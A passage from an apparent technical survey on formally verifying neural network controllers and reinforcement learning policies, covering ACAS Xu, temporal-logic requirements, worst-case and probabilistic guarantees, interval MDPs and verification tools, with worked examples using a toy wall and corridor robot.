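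The method requires a known safe envelope, and envelopes for physical systems often contain products and squares of variables, which ordinary neural network solvers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues wrote a tool for such conditions and used it on networks with up to 270 ReLU units. One was a controller they had trained to steer a Zeppelin in wind. It performed very well on average, but the tool showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input range, where unlikely gusts could make it fail.

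### Collision avoidance for aircraft

The best-known test case for both kinds of requirement is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly (1.5° per second) or strongly (3° per second), or reports "clear of conflict". Engineers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, computed a table of decisions by dynamic programming, and compressed the table into 45 neural networks, reducing its size from more than 2 GB to less than 3 MB. These networks are not deep reinforcement learning agents, but the results still matter for reinforcement learning because a finished network acts in a closed loop in the same way however it was trained.

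In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten single-decision properties of neural networks with 300 ReLU units each, using a solver that later grew into Marabou. Six properties held on every network tested. Two of these, each proved for 42 networks, require that the system never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. A seventh property held on 41 of 45 networks, and the solver timed out on the other four. For another, it timed out on the only network tested.

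The remaining two properties failed. One was that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. The solver found counterexamples for 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues judged the behaviour acceptable because the system deliberately favours repeating its previous advice, so the fault was in the requirement. The other failure was a real disagreement with the table, which they planned to correct by retraining. They also warn that Reluplex does not guarantee soundness, because it calculates with rounded numbers.

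They left open whether aircraft that follow the advice avoid collisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined this under very favourable assumptions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows all advice exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The two aircraft start more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart and must never come within 500 feet horizontally without vertical separation.

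Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, then worked backward from every possible collision to check whether it could have begun at a legitimate start. The search usually found such a start in less than a minute. When they replayed these starts with the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided.

In one of the collisions, the network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but its own aircraft is too slow to get clear. This may be a fault in the system's range more than in its decisions. The network's decision is harder to excuse in another collision, where the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path and the network turns it back into that path. In a third, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to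 the intruder jumps from −180° to 180°. These angles describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

Random testing would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulations, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the system. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes and converged, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. In 150 million such simulations, the fastest aircraft that collided flew at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

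They also proved a narrower claim, that the system with rounded inputs is safe if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covers 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It does not cover the original networks, and it checks for collisions only once per second.

Teuber and colleagues applied their envelope method to related networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. They considered intruders in level flight and ignored "clear of conflict" advice. The networks were safe when the previous advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend", and unsafe for the other six kinds of previous advice. In one counterexample, a network's advice changes from a climb to a strong descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later. When the intruder climbs or descends, there are counterexamples even for the two kinds of previous advice that were safe in level flight.

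More recent work uses the table as the requirement. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compare simplified versions of the networks with the table at every grid point. In the best designs, the networks get at least 97 percent of the points right. Each wrong answer is stored in a small correction table, which the system checks before using the network. The combined system therefore agrees with the original table at every grid point, though not necessarily between them. Even where they agree, the system is only as safe as the table, and Teuber and colleagues cite a proof that the original ACAS X proposal was unsafe. Most agents trained by deep reinforcement learning have no such table, so the requirement has to describe the behaviour directly.

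### Reaching a goal without meeting danger

A reach-avoid requirement combines safety with a goal. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) defines it for a finite horizon of N steps. Let R_t contain every state the system could be in at step t. The requirement holds if R_N lies inside the goal set and no R_t overlaps the states to avoid at step t.

Suppose the wall robot starts 5 m from the wall, must be within 1.1 m of it after seven steps, and must never come closer than 0.5 m. With a sensor error of up to 0.05 m, its distance after seven steps is between 0.98 and 1.08 m, so the requirement holds. With an error of 0.1 m, the requirement can fail however long the robot runs, because a robot whose sensor always reads 0.1 m too short never quite reaches 1.1 m. The safety requirement tolerates five times as much error as the goal, so an engineer who chose the sensor from the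 safety proof alone could end up with a robot that stops too far from the wall.

When a requirement has no fixed deadline, the order of its quantifiers matters. With a perfect sensor, for every starting distance there is a step by which the robot comes within 1.1 m, but no single step can serve as a deadline for all starting distances, because a robot that starts farther away needs longer.

To prove that a system approaches its goal, engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. With a perfect sensor, the wall robot's excess over 1 m is an example because it halves on each step.

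Requirements about order and repetition need a richer language, such as linear temporal logic, which adds "always" (G), "eventually" (F), "next" (X) and "until" (U) to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Manganaris and colleagues use the example of an office robot that must keep visiting two offices, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. "Keep visiting office 1" is written G F office1, which means that at every moment a visit still lies ahead, so no finite number of visits is enough.

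Signal temporal logic extends this to measured quantities and time limits. A requirement on six steps of the wall robot could be

G[0,6] (x ≥ 0.5) and F[0,6] (x ≤ 1.1)

A recorded run either satisfies such a formula or doesn't, but the logic also gives a numerical margin. In an example from *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017), the condition x − 3 > 0 has the margin x₀ − 3 at time 0. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) lists the rules for combining margins. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the time window, "eventually" takes the largest, "and" takes the smaller of two, and "not" reverses the sign. The run satisfies the formula if the resulting margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative.

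| Six steps from 5 m | Always at least 0.5 m | Eventually within 1.1 m | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensor | 0.563 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Reads 0.8 m too long | −0.225 | 0.825 | −0.225 |
| Reads 0.2 m too short | 0.759 | −0.159 | −0.159 |

Researchers usually call this margin "robustness", which can be confusing. The margin measures by how much one run satisfies the formula, so a large margin on one run doesn't mean the policy is robust.

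### Scoring recorded runs with ROVER

Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) use these margins in *ROVER* to evaluate policies without looking inside them. In their scheme, a regulator writes rules in signal temporal logic and computes the margin of each recorded run. The regulator then tells the designer which rules need attention, and the designer changes the reward and retrains. Sakano and colleagues tried one round of this on two agents trained with PPO, one driving in the video game Mario Kart and one steering a simulated TurtleBot3 around obstacles.

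One rule for the TurtleBot shows how the operators nest:

G ( |turn rate| > 0.2 → F[0,50] G[0,5] |turn rate| ≤ 0.2 )

A requirement on a whole run can be that whenever the robot turns sharply, it must return to gentle turning within 50 steps and keep turning gently for at least 5 steps. A requirement on a single decision could only forbid sharp turns altogether.

| Rule | Runs that obey it, before and after | Worst margin, before and after |
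|---|---|---|
| Car: stay below 90 km/h | 30%, 83% | −12, −10 |
| Car: return to the track within 60 steps | 8%, 99% | −19, −19 |
| Car: do not accelerate until a sharp turn levels out | 87%, 95% | −2.14, −2.14 |
| Robot: end sharp turns within 50 steps | 9%, 36% | −0.03, −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18%, 54% | −1.66, −0.88 |
| Robot: leave an obstacle's surroundings within 50 steps | 45%, 67% | −0.23, −0.22 |

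After retraining, more runs obeyed each of the six rules, with an average rise of 39.5 percentage points. Sakano and colleagues give 43.8, apparently because one caption lists the rise from 9 to 36 percent as 53 points instead of 27. The worst margin improved for only three of the rules. The car left the track for too long in only 1 run out of 100, but that run was as bad as the worst run before retraining. The acceleration rule had fewer violations, but the average violation worsened from −1.56 to −2.13. Margins for different rules are not comparable, since one may be in km/h and another in metres.

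It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the regulator's feedback. Sakano and colleagues describe the first TurtleBot policy as under-trained, and the second had a few hundred more episodes of training as well as a new reward. They did not compare it with a policy trained for as long on the old reward. On a real TurtleBot3, in a smaller area and at half speed, both policies reached the goal. The retrained one took a smoother path, though it turned more often than in simulation. In their abstract, they report a 27 percent improvement on the real robot, but they give no success rate for that trial, and the figure matches the rise from 9 to 36 percent in simulation.

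ROVER tests recorded runs against precisely stated rules, although its title contains the word "verification". It needs neither the network's weights nor a model of the physics, so it works for policies far too large for a solver. However, testing supports a weaker claim. Even if all 100 runs had obeyed a rule, that would establish with 95 percent confidence only that at most about 3 percent of such runs break it.

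## Stating a requirement with probabilities and rewards

The wall robot cannot be guaranteed to meet a deadline if its wheels can spin. Suppose it must be within 1.1 m of the wall after seven steps, and each move fails with probability 0.1. All seven moves fail in one run out of ten million, so no policy meets the deadline on every run. A solver would return a correct counterexample both for a good robot and for one with a broken axle, so the engineer could not tell them apart.

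The half-metre rule doesn't have this problem, because a robot that fails to move gets no closer to the wall. "Never" is still the right requirement where a policy can meet it and a single breach would be unacceptable. It is too strict when any policy can fail by chance. It also treats all failures alike, although a delivery that comes a minute late does much less harm than one that never comes.

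The alternatives are easier to calculate for a simpler robot. It starts in a corridor, nine cells from its goal, and tries to move one cell forward on each step. It loses 1 point per step until it arrives. Each move fails with probability 0.1, leaving the robot where it was. The return is −9 if every move succeeds, which happens in only 39 percent of runs. No minimum return can be guaranteed, because any number of moves can fail.

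### The worst return under bounded observation errors

An engineer can still assume worst-case sensor reports but measure the damage by the return. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial decision process for this. It extends the Markov decision process with a set B(s) of everything the sensor may report when the true state is s. An adversary picks the report and the policy acts on it, but the next state depends on the true state.

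For a fixed policy π, the worst expected return V(s) satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where π(a | ŝ) is the probability that the policy takes action a when the sensor reports ŝ. Zhang and colleagues proved that an analyst can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, and the values will converge to the solution. The requirement is that V(s) stays above a stated level for every starting state.

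Suppose the corridor robot stops when its position sensor reads 0, which should mean it has reached the goal, but the sensor can read one cell too low. A discount factor of 0.99 keeps the return of an endless run finite. With a perfect sensor, the expected return is −9.56. In the worst case, the sensor reads 0 whenever the robot is one cell short of the goal, so the robot stays there and loses a point per step forever, for a return of −100. If the sensor instead made this error on a random half of the steps, the robot would arrive only about one step later on average.

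Zhang and colleagues showed that in this model there may be no policy that is best from every starting state, because protecting one state can lower the return from another. In their three-state example, the policy that is optimal with accurate observations has zero return under attack, while a policy that picks actions at random still has a positive return. A requirement should therefore specify the starting states as well as the required level.

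Computing V exactly requires a finite list of states. For networks with continuous observations, Zhang and colleagues instead attacked the agents, which shows only that the worst return is no higher than the return under attack. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a standard agent's average return was 3,168 without disturbance and 2,915 with random errors. An existing attack reduced it to 1,799, and the strongest new attack reduced it to 733. An estimate based only on the existing attack would have been more than twice the worst return.

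They also proved a limit on the loss that does not depend on any attack. The worst-case return is lower than the normal one by at most

α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)), with α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R|

D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 19,802, although no two returns can differ by more than 200. The limit is therefore informative only if sensor errors keep D below about 0.01. The limit proved more useful in training. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for changes in the action probabilities, and one of the resulting Hopper agents scored 3,523 without disturbance and 1,403 under the strongest attack.

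### The expected return, and the chance of a much worse one

If the errors are random and the engineer knows their distribution, the requirement can be that the expected return is at least c. A second condition can limit the probability of a return far below c. Simulation can estimate both the expected return and this probability. To prove bounds on them, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, look for a function h that acts as a forecast of the remaining reward.

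They define the pre-expectation of h as the reward for the next step plus the expected value of h after it:

pre_h(s) = r(s) + E[h(s′)]

The function h is an upper reward supermartingale if it meets two conditions:

- In terminal states, where a run ends, h lies between two constants K and K′.
- In all other states, pre_h(s) ≤ h(s).

For a lower reward submartingale, the second condition is pre_h(s) ≥ h(s). An upper function proves that the expected return from a starting state s₀ is at most h(s₀) − K, and a lower function proves that it is at least h(s₀) − K′.

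To see why, add the forecast to the rewards received so far:

Yₙ = h(sₙ) + r₁ + … + rₙ

For an upper function, the second condition means that Y never rises on average from one step to the next. Y starts at h(s₀) and ends at the total return plus the value of h in the terminal state, where h is at least K. The expected return plus K is therefore at most h(s₀). The same argument holds for lower functions with the inequalities reversed.

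In the model that Zhi and colleagues use, only the observations are random, so the corridor robot's failed moves have to come from misreadings. Suppose a separate arrival sensor gives a false signal on one step in ten, and the robot then stays where it is. Take h(n) = −n/0.9, where n is the number of cells to the goal. At the goal h is 0, so K = K′ = 0. Everywhere else,

pre_h(n) = −1 + 0.9 · h(n − 1) + 0.1 · h(n) = −1 − (n − 1) − n/9 = −n/0.9 = h(n)

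Because the two sides are equal, h is both an upper and a lower function, and the expected return from nine cells away is exactly −9/0.9 = −10. Less accurate forecasts still give valid bounds. For example, h(n) = −n is an upper function and h(n) = −2n is a lower one, so the expected return from nine cells away is between −18 and −9.

The argument about the end of the run assumes that the expected number of steps is finite and that h changes by at most a fixed amount per step. Without the first assumption, the conclusion can be wrong. For example, if a robot drives away from its goal along an endless corridor and h(n) = n, then h is 0 at the goal and −1 + h(n + 1) = h(n) elsewhere, so h meets all the conditions. The theorem would then give an expected return of +9, although the robot loses a point per step forever. Zhi and colleagues therefore first use an existing method to verify that runs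 end.

They also assume that the noise distribution is known. If the arrival sensor gives a false signal on one step in five instead of one in ten, the expected return is −11.25, and the proof of −10 no longer applies.

#### Finding the function for a trained agent

Nobody can guess h by hand for real control tasks, so Zhi and colleagues train a second neural network to serve as h, using a grid of states. They then check the conditions at the grid points, with a safety margin large enough to cover the states in between. If the check fails at some states, they add those states to the training data, make the grid finer and try again. They assume every reward takes its largest possible value for upper bounds and its smallest for lower bounds, so the bounds are loose in tasks where the reward varies a lot.

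They tested the method on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), MountainCar (driving a weak car up a hill) and two benchmark systems called B1 and B2. The policies were networks with 200 to 600 hidden units, and the sensor noise was Gaussian or uniform. In all four tasks, the bounds closely enclosed the average return of 200 simulated runs from each starting state, partly because training steered the bounds towards the best and worst simulated returns. The bounds' validity does not depend on those simulations, because the final check does not use them.

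For CartPole and B1, training and checking one function took between 9 and 38 minutes. When Zhi and colleagues started with a grid twice as coarse, the method exceeded the time limit on CartPole, B1 and B2. CartPole has only four state variables, the most of any task in the study, and each additional variable greatly increases the computation needed for the check. In MountainCar, stronger noise lowered the average return but did not clearly widen the gap between the bounds.

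#### A flaw in the bound on bad runs

Zhi and colleagues also give a formula for the chance of a return far below the average, but engineers should not rely on it. Its proof limits the change in Y over a whole run by the change in the first step alone, which is not valid in general. The corridor robot is a counterexample. For a return of −15 or worse, the formula gives a probability of about 0.00004, but the true probability is 0.0015, more than 35 times as high. In the four control tasks, the observed frequencies stayed within the calculated bounds, but this does not make the proof valid. The bounds on the expected return are unaffected because they have a separate proof.

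Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid bound for the corridor robot if the engineer applies it to all the steps that matter. A return of −15 or worse means that at least 6 of the first 14 moves failed, and the inequality gives an upper bound of 0.049 on the probability of this. The bound is much higher than the true probability, but it does not understate the risk.

### A minimum over every model in an uncertainty set

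The expected return of −10 also assumes that the robot stalls at a rate of exactly 0.1, while the test of 1,000 steps only placed the rate between 0.049 and 0.151 with 99 percent confidence. The requirement can take this into account by demanding a minimum probability of success p for every model in a set 𝒫:

min over P in 𝒫 of Pr_P(success) ≥ p

An interval Markov decision process describes such a set. It has the same states, actions and rewards as an ordinary Markov decision process, but each transition has a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. Any probabilities within these bounds are possible, as long as they sum to 1 for each state and action. For a fixed policy that chooses action π(s) in state s, the robust value is the expected return under the worst of these choices:

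V(s) = min over allowed P of Σ_s′ P(s, π(s), s′) · [R(s, π(s), s′) + V(s′)]

Robust value iteration starts with a guess for V and applies this equation repeatedly. The minimum in each state is easy to find because the algorithm shifts as much probability as the bounds allow to the next states with the lowest values. To find the best policy as well, the engineer adds a maximum over actions in front of the minimum.

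For the corridor robot with stalling rate q, the equation is

V(n) = −1 + min over q from 0.049 to 0.151 of [(1 − q) · V(n − 1) + q · V(n)]

Staying put is always worse than advancing, so the expected return is lowest when q = 0.151 in every cell. The robot then loses 1/0.849 points per cell on average, and the robust value from nine cells away is −9/0.849. In the best case, q is 0.049 and the value is −9/0.951. The expected return therefore lies between −10.61 and −9.46, rounded outwards. Suilen and colleagues note that the difference between a fixed and a changing rate matters only if a run can return to the same state, as the robot does whenever it stalls. Here the worst rate is 0.151 at every visit, so the bound also covers a rate that changes within the interval.

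Rare events depend much more strongly on the rate than the average does. The probability that the robot needs 15 steps or more is 0.003 percent at a rate of 0.049 and about 400 times higher, 1.2 percent, at a rate of 0.151. An engineer who knows only that the rate is between these two values can guarantee arrival within 14 steps with a probability of at least 98.8 percent.

#### Intervals that come from grouping states

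Intervals can also result from simplifying a model whose probabilities are all known. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, verify policies that pick their actions at random. Their requirement is a limit on the probability of failure within k steps:

Pr_s(failure within k steps) ≤ p_safe for every starting state s

The states are continuous, so Bacci and Parker group them into regions. The probability that the network gives an action can vary within a region, so a solver computes lower and upper bounds on it. If the bounds are too far apart, the method splits the region. The regions and bounds form an interval Markov decision process, whose worst-case failure probability is provably at least as high as the true one. These intervals are certain to hold, unlike intervals from a test, which hold only at the test's confidence level.

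The best upper bounds on the probability of failure were 0 for an agent keeping a ball bouncing for 20 steps and 0.057 for one balancing a pendulum for 6 steps. As in the cruise-control task, the bound can depend heavily on the method's settings, such as the shape of the regions. When the ball started from a wider range of speeds, the bound for the same policy was 0.63 with rectangular regions and 0 with eight-sided ones, so an engineer who tried only rectangles might have rejected an agent that cannot fail within the 20 steps.

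Bacci and Parker allowed up to three hours for each analysis, and most of that time went into building the model. The bounds cover only the policy's own randomness.

#### Using what the transitions have in common

Estimating each transition separately can waste much of the data. Suppose the engineer had estimated a separate stalling rate for each of the nine cells, from about 111 steps each. Even if the observed rate were one in ten in every cell, the worst-case expected return would be about −12.6 instead of −10.61. Pooling the data avoids this if the true rate is the same in every cell.

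Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, extend this idea to rates that differ but depend on the same few unknowns. In their example, a rover on Mars receives messages over two unreliable satellite channels. The probability that a message arrives is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the unknown reliabilities of the channels and the weights v₁ and v₂ are known for each position. If the data from one position place this probability between l and u, then

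l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u

Every position adds a constraint of this kind, and the true reliabilities must satisfy all of them. The method keeps only the reliabilities that do and uses them to calculate narrower intervals for every transition, including transitions that never occurred in the data.

In the smallest rover benchmark, 100,000 runs with ordinary intervals bounded a policy's probability of success between 0 and 0.797, a range that is almost uninformative. With the same runs, the shared constraints narrowed the range to between 0.488 and 0.515, with 99.9 percent confidence, and increased the calculation time from 92 to 115 seconds.

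Sometimes no values of θ₁ and θ₂ satisfy all the constraints. If the transition formulas are correct, this happens with probability at most 0.001 at the confidence level used here, so it is strong evidence that a formula is wrong. Separate intervals would not reveal such an error, but the engineer can use them instead to get a valid but weaker guarantee.

### A level that most new environments meet

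All these intervals describe a single environment, which changes only as the model allows. A manufacturer of corridor robots has to consider a fleet in which each robot has its own stalling rate. The manufacturer can set a minimum return and limit the share of robots that fall below it. Requiring every robot to meet the minimum would be futile, because a robot that leaves the factory with a broken axle never reaches its goal.

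Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, a paper they extended in 2025, call this share the violation risk. For a policy π and a level L, it is

r(π, L) = P(J(π, θ) < L)

Here θ stands for the parameters that distinguish one environment from another, such as the stalling rate, and J(π, θ) is the policy's performance in that environment, which can be an expected return or a probability of success. The requirement is that the violation risk is at most ε, and the evidence must support this with confidence 1 − η.

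The engineer does not have to know the distribution of environments but must be able to draw independent samples from it. In the scenario approach, a method from optimisation theory, the engineer tests the finished policy in N new environments and takes the worst performance as L. If the engineer knows each performance exactly, the bound on the risk comes from the same calculation as for clean test runs:

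(1 − ε)ᴺ = η

With 300 environments and 99 percent confidence, ε is 1.5 percent. If the worst of 300 corridor robots stalls on a quarter of its moves, its expected return is −9/0.75 = −12. The manufacturer can then claim that at most 1.5 percent of new robots have an expected return below −12.

#### When each environment is uncertain too

In practice, the engineer knows each environment only from a limited number of runs. Schnitzer and colleagues use these runs to learn an interval Markov decision process for each environment, then compute the policy's robust value in it. This value is a lower bound on the policy's performance in that environment, and the bound is wrong with a probability of at most 0.0001. With 300 environments, however, the guaranteed probability that all the bounds are right is only about 97 percent, below the 99 percent they want for the whole claim.

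Their theorem avoids this problem by allowing for a few wrong bounds. It counts the policy as having fallen short in the affected environments, which slightly raises the bound on the violation risk but keeps the overall confidence at 99 percent.

Schnitzer and colleagues tried this on a simulated drone that has to reach a target zone without hitting an obstacle. Fifteen unknown parameters determine how likely the drone is to drift off course in different parts of the space. The researchers drew 600 environments, trained a policy on half of them and verified it on the other half, with up to a million runs in each environment. The lowest bound on the probability of success was 0.71, and the violation risk was at most 2.7 percent. When they drew 1,000 more environments, the policy fell below 0.71 in 0.3 percent of them.

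If each environment is one day's weather, the 0.71 guarantee allows up to 29 percent of flights to fail on a day when it holds, and it may not hold on up to 2.7 percent of days. A random flight on a random day therefore succeeds with probability at least 0.973 · 0.71, or about 0.69.

A few exceptionally bad environments can lower the guaranteed performance level. Schnitzer and colleagues let the engineer discard the k worst environments and use the lowest performance among the rest, but this raises the risk bound.

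| Environments discarded out of 300 | Violation risk at most | Share of 1,000 new environments below the level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Discarding test days is worthwhile if it raises the level a lot, as it would if five of 300 days had storms. The engineer should decide how many to discard before seeing the results. Each row alone holds with 99 percent confidence, but an engineer who picks the most attractive of the three after seeing them can count on only 97 percent.

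The risk bound depends more on the number of environments than on the size of the model. In a test on a communication protocol with about 81,000 states, Schnitzer and colleagues used 150 verification environments and got a bound of 5.5 percent, twice as high as with 300. The policies in these experiments were tables rather than deep networks, but the theorem applies to any policy as long as the engineer can compute a lower bound on its performance in each environment.

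A low violation risk also does not mean the policy is good. On a semi-autonomous vehicle task, one training method produced a policy with a guaranteed success probability of 0.7767 and another produced one with 0.0002, although the risk bound was 2.7 percent for both.

### What each requirement lets through

Much can still go wrong when the corridor robot meets a requirement. In the first row below, the robot moves forward whatever its position sensor reads, because the version that stops at a reading of 0 would fail.

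| Requirement | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| Expected return of at least −10 for every position error of up to one cell, with a stalling rate of 0.1 | Position errors of two cells or more |
| Expected return of at least −10 with a stalling rate of 0.1 | A return of −15 or worse in 0.15% of runs |
| Arrival within 14 steps with probability at least 0.988, for every stalling rate from 0.049 to 0.151 | A late arrival in up to 1.2% of runs, with no limit on how late |
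| Expected return of at least −12 in a new robot, with a violation risk of at most 1.5% | Up to 1.5% of robots that are much worse or never arrive |

A guarantee for the worst return moves most of the remaining risk to whoever set the bound on the errors. If the sensor's supplier promised an error of at most one cell, the supplier should be responsible for an error of two cells, but if an engineer guessed the bound, the engineer is responsible.

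An average suits an operator who pays for thousands of runs, because the fast runs offset the slow ones. It gives little assurance to someone who depends on a single run. If the robot carries blood samples, a patient whose sample arrives late gains nothing from other samples arriving early. A limit on the probability of lateness protects this patient better, and the hospital can decide whether 1.2 percent is acceptable.

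A limit on violation risk can allow all the harm to fall on one customer. Suppose a delivery robot works perfectly in 99 buildings and never works in the hundredth. A minimum success probability of 0.99 in each building excludes this case, but a violation risk of 1 percent permits it. The manufacturer may find that risk acceptable, but the customer in the hundredth building has a robot that never works. Customers therefore have a good reason to ask for a test in their own building, which would give them evidence of how well the robot works there.

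At 99 percent confidence, anyone relying on the guarantee accepts up to a 1 percent chance that the test data were misleading. A single buyer may be satisfied with that, but a regulator who approves hundreds of systems should expect to approve a few because of misleading data. If the engineer knows each environment's performance exactly, testing 600 environments instead of 300 raises the confidence in the 1.5 percent bound from 99 to 99.99 percent.

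## Choosing a method and reading its verdict

No single method can verify every requirement on a decision, a run or a probability. The table matches the main kinds of requirement to suitable methods.

| Requirement | Method | What the engineer supplies | What a positive answer means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision, small network | Exact constraint solving | The network and the set of inputs | No input in the set breaks the requirement |
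| Single decision, larger network | Bound propagation with splitting | The same | The same |
| Whole run of limited length | Reachable sets | Also the physics and a bound on every disturbance | No run of that length breaks it |
| Whole run of any length | Certificates, such as barrier functions | Also a candidate certificate | No run ever breaks it |
| Probability or expected return | Probabilistic model checking | Transition probabilities, or intervals for them | The model meets the limit |
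| Failure rate under a distribution | Statistical sampling | A source of independent runs | The rate is below the limit, with a stated confidence |

### Checking the network alone

Exact constraint solving turns the network into a list of equations and inequalities and searches for an input that breaks the requirement. Take a ReLU unit whose input z lies between −0.4 and 0.4. Its output y must satisfy

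y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 0.4a, y ≤ z + 0.4(1 − a)

where a is a switch that can be 0 or 1. Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal z, so the switch selects the unit's phase. The solver sets switches one by one and uses the inequalities to rule out whole groups of combinations at once. Given enough time, it ends with a counterexample or a proof that none exists.

Bound propagation avoids most of this search. If the switch may take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities only require that y is at least 0, at least z, and at most

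0.5z + 0.2

This straight line lies on or above the ReLU throughout the range. The method replaces each unit whose phase is uncertain with such lines and passes the resulting bounds from layer to layer, which is fast on a graphics processor. The final bounds contain every true output and usually some impossible ones. If they are too wide to settle the question, the method splits the input set, or fixes the phase of one unit, and repeats the calculation on each part. Splitting the input set helps because, as Everett explains, the straight-line bounds fit more tightly on smaller sets.

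α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with splitting, won the 2026 solver contest. Ladner and colleagues report that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Three tools settled all 186 queries about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks with a limit of under two minutes each. When researchers first posed these queries, some took days and some never finished. Harder queries remain. On 60,000 queries about image classifiers, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5 percent overall and 14 percent for one network, even with 1,000 seconds per query and networks trained to be provably robust.

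### Checking whole runs

Reachable-set methods compute, for each step, a set that contains every state the system could be in, and check that the set contains no unsafe states. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes two ways to do this. The first keeps a box for each step and computes the next box from it. The second takes more computation but gives tighter bounds, because it expresses the bounds on each later state in terms of the starting state and the disturbances, which preserves information about which values can occur together.

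Clipper's developers tested the tool on 12 standard control problems with neural network controllers. The requirement holds in eight of them, and Clipper proved six of these. None of the tools they compared could settle the other two, a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a docking spacecraft with four. Speed varied widely even on problems that several tools could solve. For a unicycle robot, an older exact solver took 16,348 seconds, Clipper took 79 and a tool called CORA took 13. All these analyses advance time in discrete steps, so the proofs don't cover the moments in between.

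Certificates cover runs of any length. A barrier function B defines an invariant set, the states where B is at most 0. This set must contain every starting state and no unsafe ones. For the wall robot with a sensor error of up to 0.2 m, B(x) = 0.8 − x defines the invariant set from the earlier proof, the distances of 0.8 m or more.

For complicated systems, engineers often train a second network as the certificate, and a solver then has to check it over the whole state space. The 2026 contest included 12 such queries, for systems with two to six state variables. The best solvers settled all of them, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. But a counterexample to a certificate does not show that the policy is unsafe. For the repaired wall robot with a delayed sensor, the condition "at least 1 m from the wall" failed as an invariant, but every run from rest was safe, so the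 engineer only needed a better certificate.

### Checking probabilities

Probabilistic model checking takes a model with a finite list of states and calculates the probability of reaching particular ones. The interval models and reward martingales described earlier give bounds of the same kind. If nobody has written down a model, analysts can estimate one from recorded runs. Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021) did this for a Turtlebot in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*. They sorted its states into bands by distance from the nearest obstacle, added a state for unrecoverable failures, and counted how often the robot moved from each band to every other.

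Suppose that, of 1,000 recorded steps in the closest band, 900 end in the same band, 95 take the robot clear and 5 end in a collision. The estimated probability that a robot in this band collides before it gets clear is 5/(5 + 95), or 5 percent. This calculation assumes that the next band depends only on the current one. But a robot driving towards the obstacle is in more danger than one at the same distance driving away, and the model treats both the same. Five collisions are also too few for a precise estimate. Dong and colleagues used the observed frequencies directly, but note that other methods can add confidence intervals.

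Statistical sampling doesn't need such a model. The engineer draws runs from the stated distribution and calculates a bound on the failure rate, as with the 459 clean runs.

### Proved, refuted or undecided

Some methods compute a set that contains every output the network can produce. If this set doesn't overlap the unsafe outputs, the requirement is proved. If the set lies entirely within the unsafe outputs, every input is a counterexample. If it overlaps them only partly, the result is undecided, because the overlap may consist of outputs that the network never produces. The survey by Marzari and colleagues says these methods find a violation only when the whole set is unsafe. An engineer who took "no violation" in that sense as a proof would accept policies that fail on half their inputs.

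Most tools therefore look for counterexamples separately, often with a gradient attack. The contest entry SuperSimple only runs an attack and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 percent as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27 percent as many. A quick attack is thus a sensible first step, and most of the effort goes into proofs.

An "undecided" verdict can mean the tool ran out of time or memory, the network contains an operation the tool doesn't support, or the bounds are too loose. When the requirement is a limit on a probability, it means the limit lies between the computed lower and upper bounds. If a policy is allowed to fail in at most 10 percent of runs and the method can only place the failure probability between 0 and 53 percent, the engineer has learned very little.

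### A false alarm on the wall robot

Suppose the wall robot is between 0.8 and 1.2 m from the wall and its sensor errs by up to 0.2 m. The reading lies between 0.6 and 1.4 m, so the robot moves between 0 and 0.2 m. Plain interval arithmetic subtracts the longest move from the shortest distance and the shortest move from the longest distance.

| | Distance (m) | Reading (m) | Move (m) | Next distance (m) |
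|---|---|---|---|---|
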